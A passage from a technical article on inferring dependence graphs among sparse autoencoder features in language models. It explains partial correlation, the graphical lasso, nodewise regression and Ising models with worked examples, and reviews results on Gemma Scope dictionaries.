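Indirect links can also easily outnumber direct ones. If the legal feature is directly linked to 50 word features, those 50 form 1,225 pairs, all of which may be correlated only because of their shared link to the legal feature. The third variable can also be the source of the text. In the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, Jiang and colleagues found that features for questions and answers co-occurred with features for software. This happened because much of the collection comes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where programming is a major subject.

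Splitting the table by the third feature and looking for a correlation within each part, as with the legal blocks, controls for that feature. This works for only a few features at a time, because each additional feature doubles the number of parts. With 20 features there are already more than a million parts, about one for every token in the sample. Holding the other 32,766 features of the Llama dictionary fixed therefore requires a model of how the features depend on each other.

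## Partial correlation and the graphical lasso

Partial correlation is the simplest way to hold thousands of features fixed at once. It is the correlation between two features after subtracting the effect of all the others on each, assuming that effect is linear. This avoids splitting the tokens into ever smaller subsets.

### Correlating the residuals

To find the partial correlation of features $a$ and $b$, fit one linear regression that predicts $a$ from all the features except $a$ and $b$, and a second that predicts $b$ from the same features. Each regression leaves a residual, the actual value minus the predicted one. The partial correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two residuals:

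$$\rho_{ab \mid \text{rest}} = \operatorname{corr}\left(z_a - \hat{z}_a,\; z_b - \hat{z}_b\right)$$

The formula works for activation strengths and for on/off values alike.

Suppose a topic feature T fires on 10% of tokens. Features A and B each fire on half of those tokens and on 1% of the others, independently of each other in both cases. In a million tokens, A and B each fire 59,000 times. They fire together 25,090 times, compared with the 3,481 expected if they were independent overall, so their correlation is 0.39. A regression of A on T predicts A's firing rate, which is 0.5 when T is on and 0.01 when it is off. The regression of B on T gives the same predictions. The residuals are the part of each feature's firing that T does not predict. Because A and B fire independently given T, their residuals are uncorrelated, and their partial correlation is exactly 0.

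With only one feature to hold fixed, the ordinary correlations are enough to calculate this:

$$\rho_{AB \mid T} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AT}\,r_{BT}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AT}^2)(1-r_{BT}^2)}}$$

A and B each have a correlation of 0.624 with T. The product of these two correlations is 0.389, which accounts for the whole correlation between A and B.

For a full dictionary, matrix inversion replaces the separate regressions for every pair. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ lists the covariance of every pair of features, with the variances on its diagonal. Its inverse $\Theta = \Sigma^{-1}$ is the precision matrix, and rescaling its entries gives every partial correlation at once:

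$$\rho_{ab \mid \text{rest}} = -\frac{\Theta_{ab}}{\sqrt{\Theta_{aa}\Theta_{bb}}}$$

For the three features above, in the order A, B, T, the two matrices are

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.056 & 0.022 & 0.044 \\ 0.022 & 0.056 & 0.044 \\ 0.044 & 0.044 & 0.090 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Theta = \begin{pmatrix} 29.5 & 0 & -14.5 \\ 0 & 29.5 & -14.5 \\ -14.5 & -14.5 & 25.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The covariance matrix has no zeros, but the precision matrix has a zero for A and B. The formula gives a partial correlation of 0.53 between T and each of A and B. If T had 50 such word features instead of two, the precision matrix would have a zero for each of the 1,225 pairs of word features, even though the features in every pair would be correlated.

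Partial correlation can also reveal exclusion, which barely shows in ordinary correlation. The "Monday" and "Tuesday" features had a correlation of only −0.001. Regressing either one on a feature that fires on all 7,000 weekday tokens gives a prediction of 1/7 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere. With the weekday feature held fixed, the partial correlation between the two days is −1/6, or about −0.17.

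Near-duplicates have the opposite effect and hide links. Suppose A and its near-duplicate A′ have a correlation of 0.95, and each has a correlation of 0.4 with B. Holding A′ fixed reduces the correlation between A and B to 0.07, because A adds almost no information about B beyond what A′ provides. Holding A fixed reduces the correlation between A′ and B in the same way. B is related to the concept that the duplicates share, yet its link to each of them is weak. This is a concern for dictionaries in which splitting and duplication are common.

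### What a zero means when the data are not Gaussian

If the variables are jointly Gaussian, a partial correlation of zero means that two variables are conditionally independent given the rest, because each variable depends on the others only linearly and a linear regression removes everything they can explain. SAE activations are nearly all zero and never negative, which is far from Gaussian, so a partial correlation of zero does not guarantee that two features are conditionally independent.

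The topic example worked anyway, because a straight line can pass through any two points and T has only two values. With two topic features it can fail. Let T1 and T2 be independent fair coins, perhaps one feature for Spanish and one for football. A and B are features for Spanish football terms. Each fires half the time when both topics are on and never otherwise, and given the topics they fire independently. The best linear prediction of A is $0.25\,T_1 + 0.25\,T_2 - 0.125$, which is wrong for every combination:

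| Topics on | Share of tokens | Firing rate of A | Linear prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 0.5 | 0.375 | +0.125 |
| One | 50% | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| Neither | 25% | 0 | −0.125 | +0.125 |

The regression for B makes the same errors on the same tokens, so the two residuals have a covariance of $0.125^2 \approx 0.0156$. Each residual has a variance of about 0.0781, which gives a partial correlation of 0.2 even though A and B are conditionally independent. More data would make this estimate more precise but would not move it toward zero.

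The regression fails because it has no term for the two topics occurring together. Adding the product $T_1T_2$ as an extra variable makes the prediction exact and returns the partial correlation to 0. Loh and Wainwright (2013), in *Structure Estimation for Discrete Graphical Models*, proved a general version of this. In a graph with a line between every two directly dependent variables, a third variable separates a pair if every path between the two passes through it. If the variables are on/off, the precision matrix has a zero for any pair that a single other variable separates, as T separates A and B in the first example. When separating a pair takes two or more variables, the ordinary precision matrix generally has no zero for that pair, and the analysis also needs the products of the separating variables.

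Their smallest counterexample has four on/off variables in a ring, each directly linked to its two neighbours. Opposite variables are conditionally independent, but the precision matrix has no zeros. Adding the product of one opposite pair as an extra variable makes the other pair's entry zero. For four variables in a chain, the precision matrix has the correct zeros without any added products. In practice, a researcher must already know the graph to choose which products to add, and adding every pairwise product would give the Llama dictionary about 537 million extra columns.

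Models designed for on/off data can also fail here if they include only pairwise links. Such a model can reproduce the Spanish football example with no coupling between A and B, but only in the limit of infinitely strong couplings to the topics. Suppose A and B also fire on 1% of the tokens where the two topics are not both on. Then no pairwise model fits exactly, because the topics' joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects, even on the logarithmic scale these models use. The closest pairwise model, which matches every firing rate and co-activation rate, gives A and B a false coupling of about 0.14. This is weak compared with the couplings of about 3.8 between each of them and the topics. The partial correlation between A and B in this version is about 0.18.

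### A penalty that produces zeros

In real data, sampling noise makes every entry of the inverted covariance matrix at least slightly different from zero. With fewer tokens than features the inverse does not exist, and for the on/off codes of a TopK SAE it never does, because the number of active features is fixed. The graphical lasso deals with both problems by choosing the $\Theta$ that maximises

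$$\log\det\Theta - \operatorname{tr}(S\Theta) - \lambda \sum_{a \neq b} |\Theta_{ab}|,$$

where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the sample. The first two terms measure how well a Gaussian distribution with precision matrix $\Theta$ fits the data. On their own they would lead straight back to the inverse of $S$. The third is an L1 penalty like the one that keeps SAE codes sparse, and it sets many entries to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser graph. (Some versions also penalise the diagonal.)

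The penalty $\lambda$ limits how far the fitted model's covariance for any pair of features can be from the sample covariance. The two differ by exactly $\lambda$ for linked pairs and by at most $\lambda$ for unlinked pairs.

This can produce false links even with unlimited data. In the single-topic example, with each feature rescaled to a variance of 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty lowers the fitted correlation of A and B with T from 0.624 to 0.524. Without a direct link between A and B, their fitted correlation would be only $0.524^2 \approx 0.274$, while their true correlation is 0.389. The difference of 0.115 exceeds $\lambda$, so the graphical lasso adds a link, with a partial correlation of about 0.02. The false link disappears only once $\lambda$ reaches about 0.25, when the fitted correlations with T have fallen to about 0.38. Discarding very small entries afterwards is a milder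 remedy, and Loh and Wainwright include this step in their version of the method.

They also show that the graphical lasso finds the right graph for on/off data, given enough samples and some further conditions, if a single variable is enough to separate each unlinked pair. For other graphs it is generally wrong however large the sample, because the matrix it estimates has zeros in the wrong places.

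The result also depends on the units. *Identifying Network Hubs with the Partial Correlation Graphical Lasso* (Bogdan, Chojecki and colleagues, 2025) gives a precision matrix with off-diagonal entries of 1, 2 and 3 whose partial correlations are −0.5, −0.4 and −0.3, so the penalty falls most heavily on the weakest relationship. The imbalance could be severe for SAE features. A partial correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a precision entry of about −100 for two on/off features that each fire on 0.2% of tokens, but only about −1.3 for two that each fire on 20%. Without rescaling, increasing the penalty would remove links between rare features long before equally strong links between common ones.

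The usual solution is to rescale every feature to a variance of 1. This only partly works, because the penalty still depends on how well the other features predict each one. The 50 word features together predict their topic feature almost perfectly, which raises the topic's diagonal entry. Its links then get a heavier penalty than links with the same partial correlation elsewhere. Arenaza, Samengo and Risau-Gusman (2026) note in *A Partial Correlation Spike-and-Slab Estimator for Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models* that standardising can make the estimate worse, particularly when some variables have many more links than others.

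A version of the graphical lasso first proposed in 2024 penalises the partial correlations themselves, so rescaling the variables does not change the graph. Bogdan and colleagues prove that it recovers the right graph under conditions that are often much weaker than those the standard graphical lasso needs, especially in graphs with hubs. However, the problem is no longer convex, so an algorithm may stop at a local optimum. They show that the solution is unique if the penalty is small or the correlations are all close to zero. Most pairs of SAE features would have correlations close to zero, but near-duplicates would not.

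This version still shrinks large partial correlations. Arenaza and colleagues propose a method that leaves large ones almost unchanged and pushes small ones towards zero. In simulations with 256 variables and between 32 and 4,096 samples, more than 97% of the links it reported were real in every condition where it found any true links. These results are encouraging for Gaussian data, but 256 variables is less than a hundredth of the size of the Llama dictionary, and a better penalty doesn't address the Spanish football problem.

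### One regression per feature

The graphical lasso was hard to run on large problems from the start. The running time of the early general-purpose solvers grew with the sixth power of the number of variables (Mateos, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Topology Identification and Inference over Graphs*). Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *Sparse inverse covariance estimation with the lasso*, developed a much faster algorithm, which solved problems with 1,000 variables in about a minute. In their dense test cases, doubling the number of variables from 200 to 400 made it take nearly eight times as long. At that rate, the Llama dictionary would have taken more than a week on their computer. Modern hardware is far faster, but the matrix for this dictionary has more than a billion entries, and the algorithm has to update all of them repeatedly.

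Nodewise regression avoids estimating the whole matrix. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-Dimensional Graphs and Variable Selection with the Lasso*, predict each variable from all the others with a separate regression. For feature $a$, the method chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(z_a^{(t)} - \sum_{b \neq a}\theta_b\, z_b^{(t)}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{b \neq a}|\theta_b|$$

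over $n$ tokens, after subtracting each feature's mean. This is the lasso, an ordinary regression with an L1 penalty on its weights. The features that keep a nonzero weight are the neighbours of $a$. The link to partial correlation is direct, because without the penalty and with unlimited data the weight on $b$ is $-\Theta_{ab}/\Theta_{aa}$, which is zero exactly when the partial correlation is. Meinshausen and Bühlmann also recommend rescaling the variables to equal variance first.

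The regression that predicts $a$ may select $b$ even when the regression that predicts $b$ does not select $a$. An AND rule links the pair only if both regressions select the other feature, and an OR rule links it if either does.

Like nodewise regression, Friedman and colleagues' algorithm fits a lasso regression for each variable, but it uses the current estimate of the covariance matrix in place of the sample's and repeats until the estimates converge. Nodewise regression is roughly a single pass of this algorithm with the sample covariances. It was only about three times faster in their tests. Its main advantage for large dictionaries is that the regressions are independent, so they can run on different machines without holding the full matrix in memory, and each can use a short list of candidate neighbours instead of the whole dictionary.

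Nodewise regression also handles the topic example better. With equal variances, the regression for A gives B zero weight at every penalty, whereas the graphical lasso linked them at every penalty below 0.25. This agrees with Meinshausen and Bühlmann's analysis, in which one of the main conditions for finding the right neighbours always holds in graphs without loops. But the regressions are linear, so with enough data and a small enough penalty they would link A and B in the Spanish football example too.

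The penalty that best predicts new data lets in false neighbours, as Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove with an example in which only one pair of variables is related and all the others are independent. As the sample and the number of variables grow, the probability of selecting a wrong set of neighbours for one of the pair approaches 1. A few irrelevant variables with tiny weights do little harm to prediction, but each adds a false link to the graph. Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend a larger penalty, set to limit the chance of joining parts that are separate in the true graph. With that penalty and a few hundred observations, the method was reasonably accurate in simulated Gaussian graphs with several thousand variables.

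A short list of candidates can leave out true neighbours. Loh and Wainwright analyse a version that first discards all variables with a low correlation to the target. Their guarantee requires every true neighbour to have a noticeable correlation with the target. "Monday" and "Tuesday" fail that requirement, because in a million tokens their ordinary correlation is only one standard error from zero. The screening step would therefore discard the pair before the regression that could detect it.

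### Graphs of Gemma Scope features

*preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applied nodewise regression to Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. The largest test used a dictionary of about 131,000 features for layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B and text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. On average, about 134 features were active per token, so the mean firing rate was 0.1%.

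The author took 200 activation samples per feature and calculated the correlations between features. A significance test then screened these correlations, and each feature kept only its strongest candidates. A lasso regression for each feature, with a sweep over penalty values, selected neighbours from the candidates, and an AND rule decided which links to keep. The author repeated the whole procedure on 30 random samples. Each repeat had a control in which the author shuffled every feature's activations separately, which destroys all relationships between features but preserves how often and how strongly each one fires. Links found in the shuffled data show how many to expect by chance:

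| Repeats in which a link appears (at least) | Links found | Expected by chance | Estimated share of false links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| 5 | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1,389 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 302 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the links that appear at least once could therefore be noise, so a single run is almost useless. Requiring a link to appear twice removes 99% of the chance links and keeps more than a quarter of those found in the real data. The remaining 57,047 links average less than one per feature, and at least 17,000 features have none.

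The dictionary has about 8.6 billion pairs of features. If chance links fell evenly among them, only about two pairs would be linked in more than one of the 30 repeats, but the shuffled control gave 1,981. Some pairs must be far more prone to chance links than others, presumably because of how their activations are distributed. The control is important because a calculation that treated all pairs alike would have missed this. However, the author ran only one shuffle per repeat, so the estimates for the rarest events are rough.

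The percentages in the last column also need some caution. The author used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%. Some correction is essential, because testing 8.6 billion pairs at the usual 5% level would accept about 430 million by chance. But as Mateos and colleagues point out, the procedure's guarantee applies to independent tests, and tests of links in the same graph are rarely independent. At two repeats, the estimate of 3.5% is well below the limit, which leaves some room for error.

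For closer inspection the author used only the 302 links that appeared in all 30 repeats. These join 227 features, less than 0.2% of the dictionary. The largest connected cluster has 98 features. Five smaller ones, with five to nine features each, have clear grammatical themes:

- possessive pronouns
- forms of "to be"
- "which", "who" or "that" followed by a verb
- "has been"
- negations such as "not" and "didn't"

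Most of the remaining clusters are tiny and appear to consist of duplicates. The large cluster divides into less tidy groups, including one for names and places and others that mix technical jargon, legal language and code. The author identified these themes by reading the features and did not compare the groups with randomly assembled ones.

Link strength was only weakly related to the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions. The graph therefore contains information that a search for similar directions would miss, although apart from the duplicates, most of it is about common grammatical patterns. The author calls this set a linguistic backbone and hopes to make better use of the full 57,047 links, which would cover much more of the dictionary.

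Stability across repeats shows that a link is not a product of sampling noise, but the link may still be indirect. The false link between A and B in the Spanish football example comes from the text and the method, so with enough data it would appear in all 30 repeats. So would a link due to a topic that no feature records. Shuffling would not expose either one, because it destroys indirect relationships along with direct ones. All 30 samples also came from FineWeb, so a stable link could still reflect a peculiarity of that dataset. The author acknowledges most of this, describing the graph as a thinned-out version of the correlations and the work as a proof of concept.

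*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* (ICML 2026) addresses the last of these problems by comparing two collections of text, FineWeb and biology material from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. It applies nodewise regression to Gemma Scope features on each collection, with a similar calibration against chance. The graphs were again sparse, stable and clustered, and many neighbouring features had related meanings. Some of the structure appeared in both collections and some in only one. The shared structure is more likely to reflect the model or its dictionary, while the rest may reflect how topics and words combine in a particular kind of text.

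The paper also found that raw correlations did not explain the graphs well. This is useful, because the regressions would be pointless if they only reproduced the strongest correlations. But the extra structure may still be wrong, since a linear method can also depart from the raw correlations by adding false links.

The paper screens by support, the set of tokens on which a feature is active, rather than by correlation. This presumably keeps pairs that are active on enough of the same tokens, which would be a sensible way to avoid correlations that depend on one or two coincidences. But features that never fire together share no tokens, so this screen would discard the pair "Monday" and "Tuesday", as the LessWrong procedure would. Both graphs can find features that fire together, such as duplicates, parents and children, or words in the same construction, but they are unlikely to link the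 members of a shattered concept except through another feature that fires alongside them.

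## Maximum entropy and the Ising model

The graphical lasso assumes that a feature can take any value, positive or negative, but a binarised feature is either on or off. The Ising model is the counterpart for on/off data. Ernst Ising published it in 1925 as a model of magnetism, in which each atom points up or down and influences its neighbours. Neuroscientists later applied it to neurons that fire or stay silent, and Bhalla and colleagues then applied it to SAE features.

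### From measured rates to a distribution

A dictionary of $N$ features has $2^N$ possible on/off patterns, and no amount of text could show how common each one is. Text does show how often each feature fires and how often each pair fires together. Call these rates $f_a$ and $f_{ab}$. Many different distributions over patterns reproduce the same rates. The principle of maximum entropy selects the one with the largest entropy,

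$$H = -\sum_{s} p(s)\ln p(s),$$

which is highest when all patterns are equally likely and lower the more the distribution favours some over others. The chosen distribution has no structure beyond what the rates require. The real data can have more structure than this, but not less, as Tkačik, Schneidman and colleagues (2009), in *Spin glass models for a network of real neurons*, point out.

To find the maximum, attach a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint: $\eta$ for the probabilities summing to 1, $h_a$ for each firing rate and $J_{ab}$ for each co-activation rate. Setting the derivative with respect to $p(s)$ to zero gives

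$$-\ln p(s) - 1 + \eta + \sum_a h_a s_a + \sum_{a<b} J_{ab}\, s_a s_b = 0.$$

Solving for $p(s)$ produces the Ising model:

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_a h_a s_a + \sum_{a<b} J_{ab}\, s_a s_b\Big)$$

The constant $Z$ is the sum of the exponential over all $2^N$ patterns, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers $h_a$ are called fields, and the multipliers $J_{ab}$ are called couplings. Fitting the model means finding the fields and couplings at which it reproduces the measured rates.

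A coupling has a direct interpretation. Hold every other feature in some fixed state $r$ and compare the four states of $a$ and $b$. Everything cancels except

$$J_{ab} = \ln\frac{p(1,1 \mid r)\;p(0,0 \mid r)}{p(1,0 \mid r)\;p(0,1 \mid r)}.$$

The fraction is an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of $a$ firing change when $b$ is on. A coupling of 2 multiplies the odds by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and a coupling of −2 divides them by the same factor. Under the model, this factor is the same for every state of the other features. The field $h_a$ is the log-odds of $a$ firing when all the others are off.

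These readings apply to 0/1 coding. With on and off written as +1 and −1, the coupling is a quarter of the log-odds ratio, and the field no longer refers to the case where everything else is off. Published values need some care because conventions differ. *Ensemble Inhibition and Excitation in the Human Cortex* (Zanoci, Dehghani and Tegmark, 2018) uses −1/+1 coding and counts each pair twice, which halves the couplings again. *Faster solutions of the inverse pairwise Ising problem* (Broderick, Dudík and colleagues, 2007) puts a minus sign in front of both sums, so its positive couplings favour exclusion.

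### Three features by hand

With three features, it is possible to find the maximum without a computer. Take the topic feature T and the word features A and B from the partial-correlation example. In a million tokens, T fires on 100,000 and A and B on 59,000 each. T coincides with each of them on 50,000 tokens, and A and B coincide on 25,090. These six counts determine how often each of the eight patterns occurs, except for one unknown, the number $t$ of tokens on which all three fire:

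| Features on | Tokens | At maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and T | $t$ | 25,000 |
| A and B | $25{,}090 - t$ | 90 |
| A and T | $50{,}000 - t$ | 25,000 |
| B and T | $50{,}000 - t$ | 25,000 |
| A only | $t - 16{,}090$ | 8,910 |
| B only | $t - 16{,}090$ | 8,910 |
| T only | $t$ | 25,000 |
| None | $907{,}090 - t$ | 882,090 |

No count can be negative, so $t$ lies between 16,090 and 25,090. Raising $t$ by one adds a token to each pattern with an odd number of active features and removes one from each of the rest. Entropy peaks where the product of the first four counts equals the product of the other four, which rearranges to

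$$\frac{t \cdot t}{(50{,}000-t)^2} = \frac{(25{,}090-t)(907{,}090-t)}{(t-16{,}090)^2}.$$

The left side is the odds ratio of A and B when T is on, and the right side is their odds ratio when T is off. Maximum entropy therefore makes the association between A and B equally strong in both cases. Only $t = 25{,}000$ satisfies this. Both sides then equal 1, so the coupling between A and B is $\ln 1 = 0$. The odds ratio of A and T is 99, so their coupling is about 4.6. Without T in the model, A and B would have an odds ratio of about 20 and a coupling of 3.0.

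The true count is also 25,000, because A and B are independent given the topic. Other data could have the same six rates but a different $t$. The model would then mispredict how often all three fire together, so it matters whether pairwise statistics are enough.

Proteins with known structures provide a way to test couplings. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and positions that touch when the chain folds tend to change together over evolution. Positions that don't touch can also be correlated, through other positions that link them. *Inverse statistical problems* (2017) reproduces a result for one bacterial protein, where only about half of the 20 most correlated pairs of positions were close together. Ranking pairs by coupling instead, using a version of the Ising model with 21 states per position rather than two, considerably reduced the share of false contacts.

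### What a zero coupling means

With all other features held fixed, the model for $a$ and $b$ reduces to

$$p(s_a, s_b \mid \text{rest}) \propto \exp(\alpha s_a + \beta s_b + J_{ab}\, s_a s_b),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ collect the fields and the influence of the other active features. If $J_{ab}$ is zero, the expression splits into one factor for $a$ and another for $b$, so the two are conditionally independent. If it is not zero, no such split exists. This is the Markov property: in an Ising model, a coupling is zero exactly when the two features are conditionally independent given all the others.

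The property requires every on/off pattern to have positive probability. If three features always fire together, the state of any one determines the other two, so each pair is conditionally independent given the third. A graph based on conditional independence would therefore show no links among them. Near-duplicate features come close to this case, and a TopK SAE violates the requirement because it rules out every pattern that does not have exactly $k$ active features.

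The property also holds only for data that follow an Ising model. Bhalla and colleagues derive it from the Hammersley–Clifford theorem and use it to justify treating the couplings as the conditional-independence graph of SAE features. But the theorem also allows terms that involve three or more features. Loh and Wainwright give the general formula, and the Ising model is the special case in which only pairs interact. If the data's distribution includes higher-order terms, a fitted coupling can be nonzero for a conditionally independent pair, as in the Spanish football example.

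### One logistic regression per feature

Maximising entropy subject to the measured rates gives the same answer as choosing the fields and couplings that make the observed codes most probable, as Broderick and colleagues show. The log-likelihood per token is

$$\sum_a h_a f_a + \sum_{a<b} J_{ab} f_{ab} - \ln Z,$$

and its slope with respect to $J_{ab}$ is the measured co-activation rate minus the rate in the model. An algorithm can therefore raise the coupling of any pair that fires together too rarely in the model, lower it for any pair that does so too often, and repeat. The likelihood has only one peak, so in principle this always leads to the right place.

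The main obstacle to fitting the model is computing $Z$. For the Llama dictionary, $Z$ is a sum of $2^{32{,}768}$ terms, a number with 9,865 digits, and the algorithm must recompute the model's rates after every adjustment. Random sampling can replace the full sum when there are few variables. Broderick and colleagues used it to cut the fitting time for 40 neurons from many days to tens of minutes. Zanoci and colleagues fitted 92 neurons with 4,278 fields and couplings, whereas the Llama dictionary would need about 537 million. Their fits reached slightly different values from different starting points, which they attributed to multiple local optima. Noise in the sampling is a more likely cause, since the exact likelihood has a single peak.

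Julian Besag proposed a way around $Z$ in 1974. Instead of the probability of a whole pattern, his method uses the probability of each feature's state given all the others. This is a ratio in which $Z$ cancels:

$$P(s_a = 1 \mid \text{rest}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-h_a - \sum_{b\neq a} J_{ab}\, s_b\big)}$$

This is the formula for logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes/no outcome. The field is the intercept and the couplings are the weights. In the topic example, the regression for A has an intercept of −4.6, a weight of 4.6 on T and a weight of 0 on B, so A fires with probability 0.5 when T is on and 0.01 when T is off.

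Multiplying these probabilities over all features and tokens gives the pseudo-likelihood. With unlimited data from an Ising model, it peaks at the same fields and couplings as the true likelihood. The time needed to compute it grows only polynomially with the number of features. However, computing it requires the codes themselves, not just the firing and co-activation rates that the exact method uses.

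Each regression is also a maximum-entropy model. In *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, Lynn (2025) shows that, among models that match a neuron's average activity and its correlation with each input, logistic regression is the least structured way to predict that neuron. He applied the method to a recording of 11,445 neurons in mouse visual cortex, about a third as many variables as in the Llama dictionary, and modelled 100 of them as outputs. While the mice viewed natural images, the median output neuron needed 108 inputs to reproduce its co-activation with all the others. This is encouraging for large dictionaries, but Lynn considered only inputs that fired with the output at least once. For SAE features, that rule would exclude "Tuesday" from the regression for "Monday".

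### Choosing the penalty

Without a penalty, some parameters have no finite estimate. A feature that never fires gets a field of minus infinity, and two features that never coincide get a coupling of minus infinity. Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*, add the L1 penalty familiar from the lasso and minimise

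$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln P\big(s_a^{(t)} \mid \text{rest}^{(t)}\big) + \lambda \sum_{b \neq a} |J_{ab}|$$

for each feature over $n$ tokens. They prove that, with enough data, this finds all the right neighbours and the signs of their couplings, provided that neighbours and non-neighbours are not too closely correlated. Near-duplicate features would strain that condition.

The penalty removes a coupling when the measured co-activation rate is within $\lambda$ of the rate that the rest of the regression predicts. This makes it more likely to miss pairs of rare features that exclude each other, because their predicted rate is already tiny and the measured rate can't fall below zero. Rescaling the features to equal variance reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

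IsingFit, a procedure introduced in *A new method for constructing networks from binary data* (2014), chooses $\lambda$ automatically. Its first application was to symptoms of depression and anxiety in 1,108 people. For each variable, it fits the regression at a range of penalties and keeps the fit with the lowest extended Bayesian information criterion (EBIC),

$$\text{EBIC} = -2\ell + m\ln n + 2\gamma\, m \ln(N-1),$$

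where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, $m$ the number of neighbours and $\gamma$ a setting that controls how strict the criterion is. The last term compensates for the number of candidates. With a million tokens, the Llama dictionary and $\gamma = 0.5$, each extra neighbour must raise the log-likelihood by about 12.1. With $\gamma = 0$ the bar would be 6.9. The best of 32,767 unrelated candidates would typically gain about 9 by chance, so the ordinary criterion would often admit a false neighbour where the extended one would not.

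Each pair then has two estimates, one from each feature's regression, and sampling noise makes them differ. *Major Stress-Related Symptoms During the Lockdown*, a psychology study, describes averaging the two. *The prevalence of mental disorders and patterns of comorbidity*, a study of prisoners, used $\gamma = 0.25$ and the AND rule. It also kept only positive links, because the aim was to find disorders that occur together. Keeping only positive links between SAE features would discard the negative couplings that identify a shattered concept.

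Bhalla and colleagues follow IsingFit with $\gamma = 0.5$, but they force the two estimates of each coupling to be equal throughout the fit instead of combining them afterwards. This joins all the regressions into one large optimisation, which was manageable in their synthetic benchmark of 512 features and therefore about 131,000 couplings. For larger problems, *Inverse statistical problems* recommends separate regressions because they are simpler and faster.

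### The Gaussian and Ising models side by side

The Gaussian distribution behind the graphical lasso is also a maximum-entropy model. Maximising entropy over variables that can take any real value, given their means and covariances, produces the Gaussian, and restricting the values to 0 and 1 produces the Ising model. The terms of the two models correspond:

| | Gaussian model | Ising model |
|---|---|---|
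| Values a feature can take | Any number | 0 or 1 |
| Statistics matched | Means and covariances | Firing and co-activation rates |
| Parameter for a pair | $-\Theta_{ab}$ | $J_{ab}$ |
| Normalising term | $\log\det\Theta$, about $N^3$ operations | $\ln Z$, a sum of $2^N$ terms |
| Regression for one feature | Linear | Logistic |

On binarised codes, both models use the same statistics, because the firing and co-activation rates determine the covariances. They differ in how they compute each pair's parameter from those statistics.

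A method from physics called the mean-field approximation connects the two. It replaces the changing states of a feature's neighbours with their averages. In −1/+1 coding, with $m_a$ the average state of feature $a$, this gives

$$h_a = \operatorname{artanh} m_a - \sum_{b\neq a} J_{ab}\, m_b.$$

The derivative of $h_a$ with respect to $m_b$ is therefore $-J_{ab}$. In any Ising model, the derivative of $m_a$ with respect to $h_b$ is the covariance of $a$ and $b$. The two sets of derivatives form matrices that are inverses of each other, so

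$$J_{ab} \approx -(C^{-1})_{ab} = -\Theta_{ab},$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix. Changing to 0/1 coding multiplies both sides by four, so the formula holds in either coding. Inverting the covariance matrix thus gives an approximate Ising model.

In the topic example, the approximation correctly gives A and B a coupling of zero, but it gives A and T a coupling of 14.5 when the true value is 4.6. A correction by the physicists Thouless, Anderson and Palmer, which accounts for how a variable's fluctuations affect it in turn through its neighbours, reduces this to 5.1. The next table compares the measures for five pairs, each considered alone in a million tokens:

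| Pair | Coincidences (expected by chance) | Correlation | Mean-field value, $-\Theta_{ab}$ | Coupling, $J_{ab}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each on half of tokens | 270,000 (250,000) | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Medical, abbreviation | 400 (2) | 0.28 | 217 | 6.0 |
| Each on 1% of tokens | 1,000 (100) | 0.09 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Each on 1% of tokens | 10 (100) | −0.009 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Monday, Tuesday | 0 (1) | −0.001 | −1.0 | −∞ |

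The mean-field value and the coupling are almost equal when two features coincide about as often as chance predicts. For rare features, if $x$ is the ratio of observed to expected coincidences, the mean-field value is roughly $x - 1$ and the coupling roughly $\ln x$, so they differ widely when $x$ is large or close to zero.

### Rare features that exclude each other

Because of the logarithm, attraction and exclusion of the same strength give couplings of almost equal size. In the table, the pair that coincides ten times as often as chance has a coupling of 2.5, and the pair that coincides a tenth as often as chance has a coupling of −2.3, while their correlations differ tenfold in size. Zanoci and colleagues saw a similar contrast in recordings from the human cortex. Of their 92 neurons, 65 fired in less than 3% of time windows, and the covariances among these 65 were close to zero. Yet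 the couplings across the whole population were spread roughly evenly on both sides of zero.

A large negative coupling may still rest on little evidence. The coupling of −2.3 depends on ten coincidences and has a standard error of about 0.3, compared with less than 0.04 for its positive counterpart. "Monday" and "Tuesday" have a coupling of minus infinity because of a single missing coincidence. Adding "Tuesday" to the regression for "Monday" raises the log-likelihood by only 1.0, and EBIC requires 12.1, so IsingFit would leave the pair unlinked.

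If the dictionary also has a general weekday feature, the same addition raises the log-likelihood by about 167, which is easily enough for a link. The Ising model therefore depends on this background feature as much as partial correlation does. Its main advantage for such pairs is a better scale for the strength of exclusion, because it does not need much less text than partial correlation to detect the exclusion.

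### The price of on/off data

The Gaussian model can also use activation strengths, which the Ising model discards. Suppose a concept is present on 1% of tokens, and two features always fire with it, one with strength $u$ and the other with strength $1-u$, where $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The two features are always on together in the on/off data, which gives the strongest possible positive coupling, but their strengths have a correlation of −1 on the tokens where they fire. The "some of" and "all of" features in Gemma 2 2B behave a little like this.

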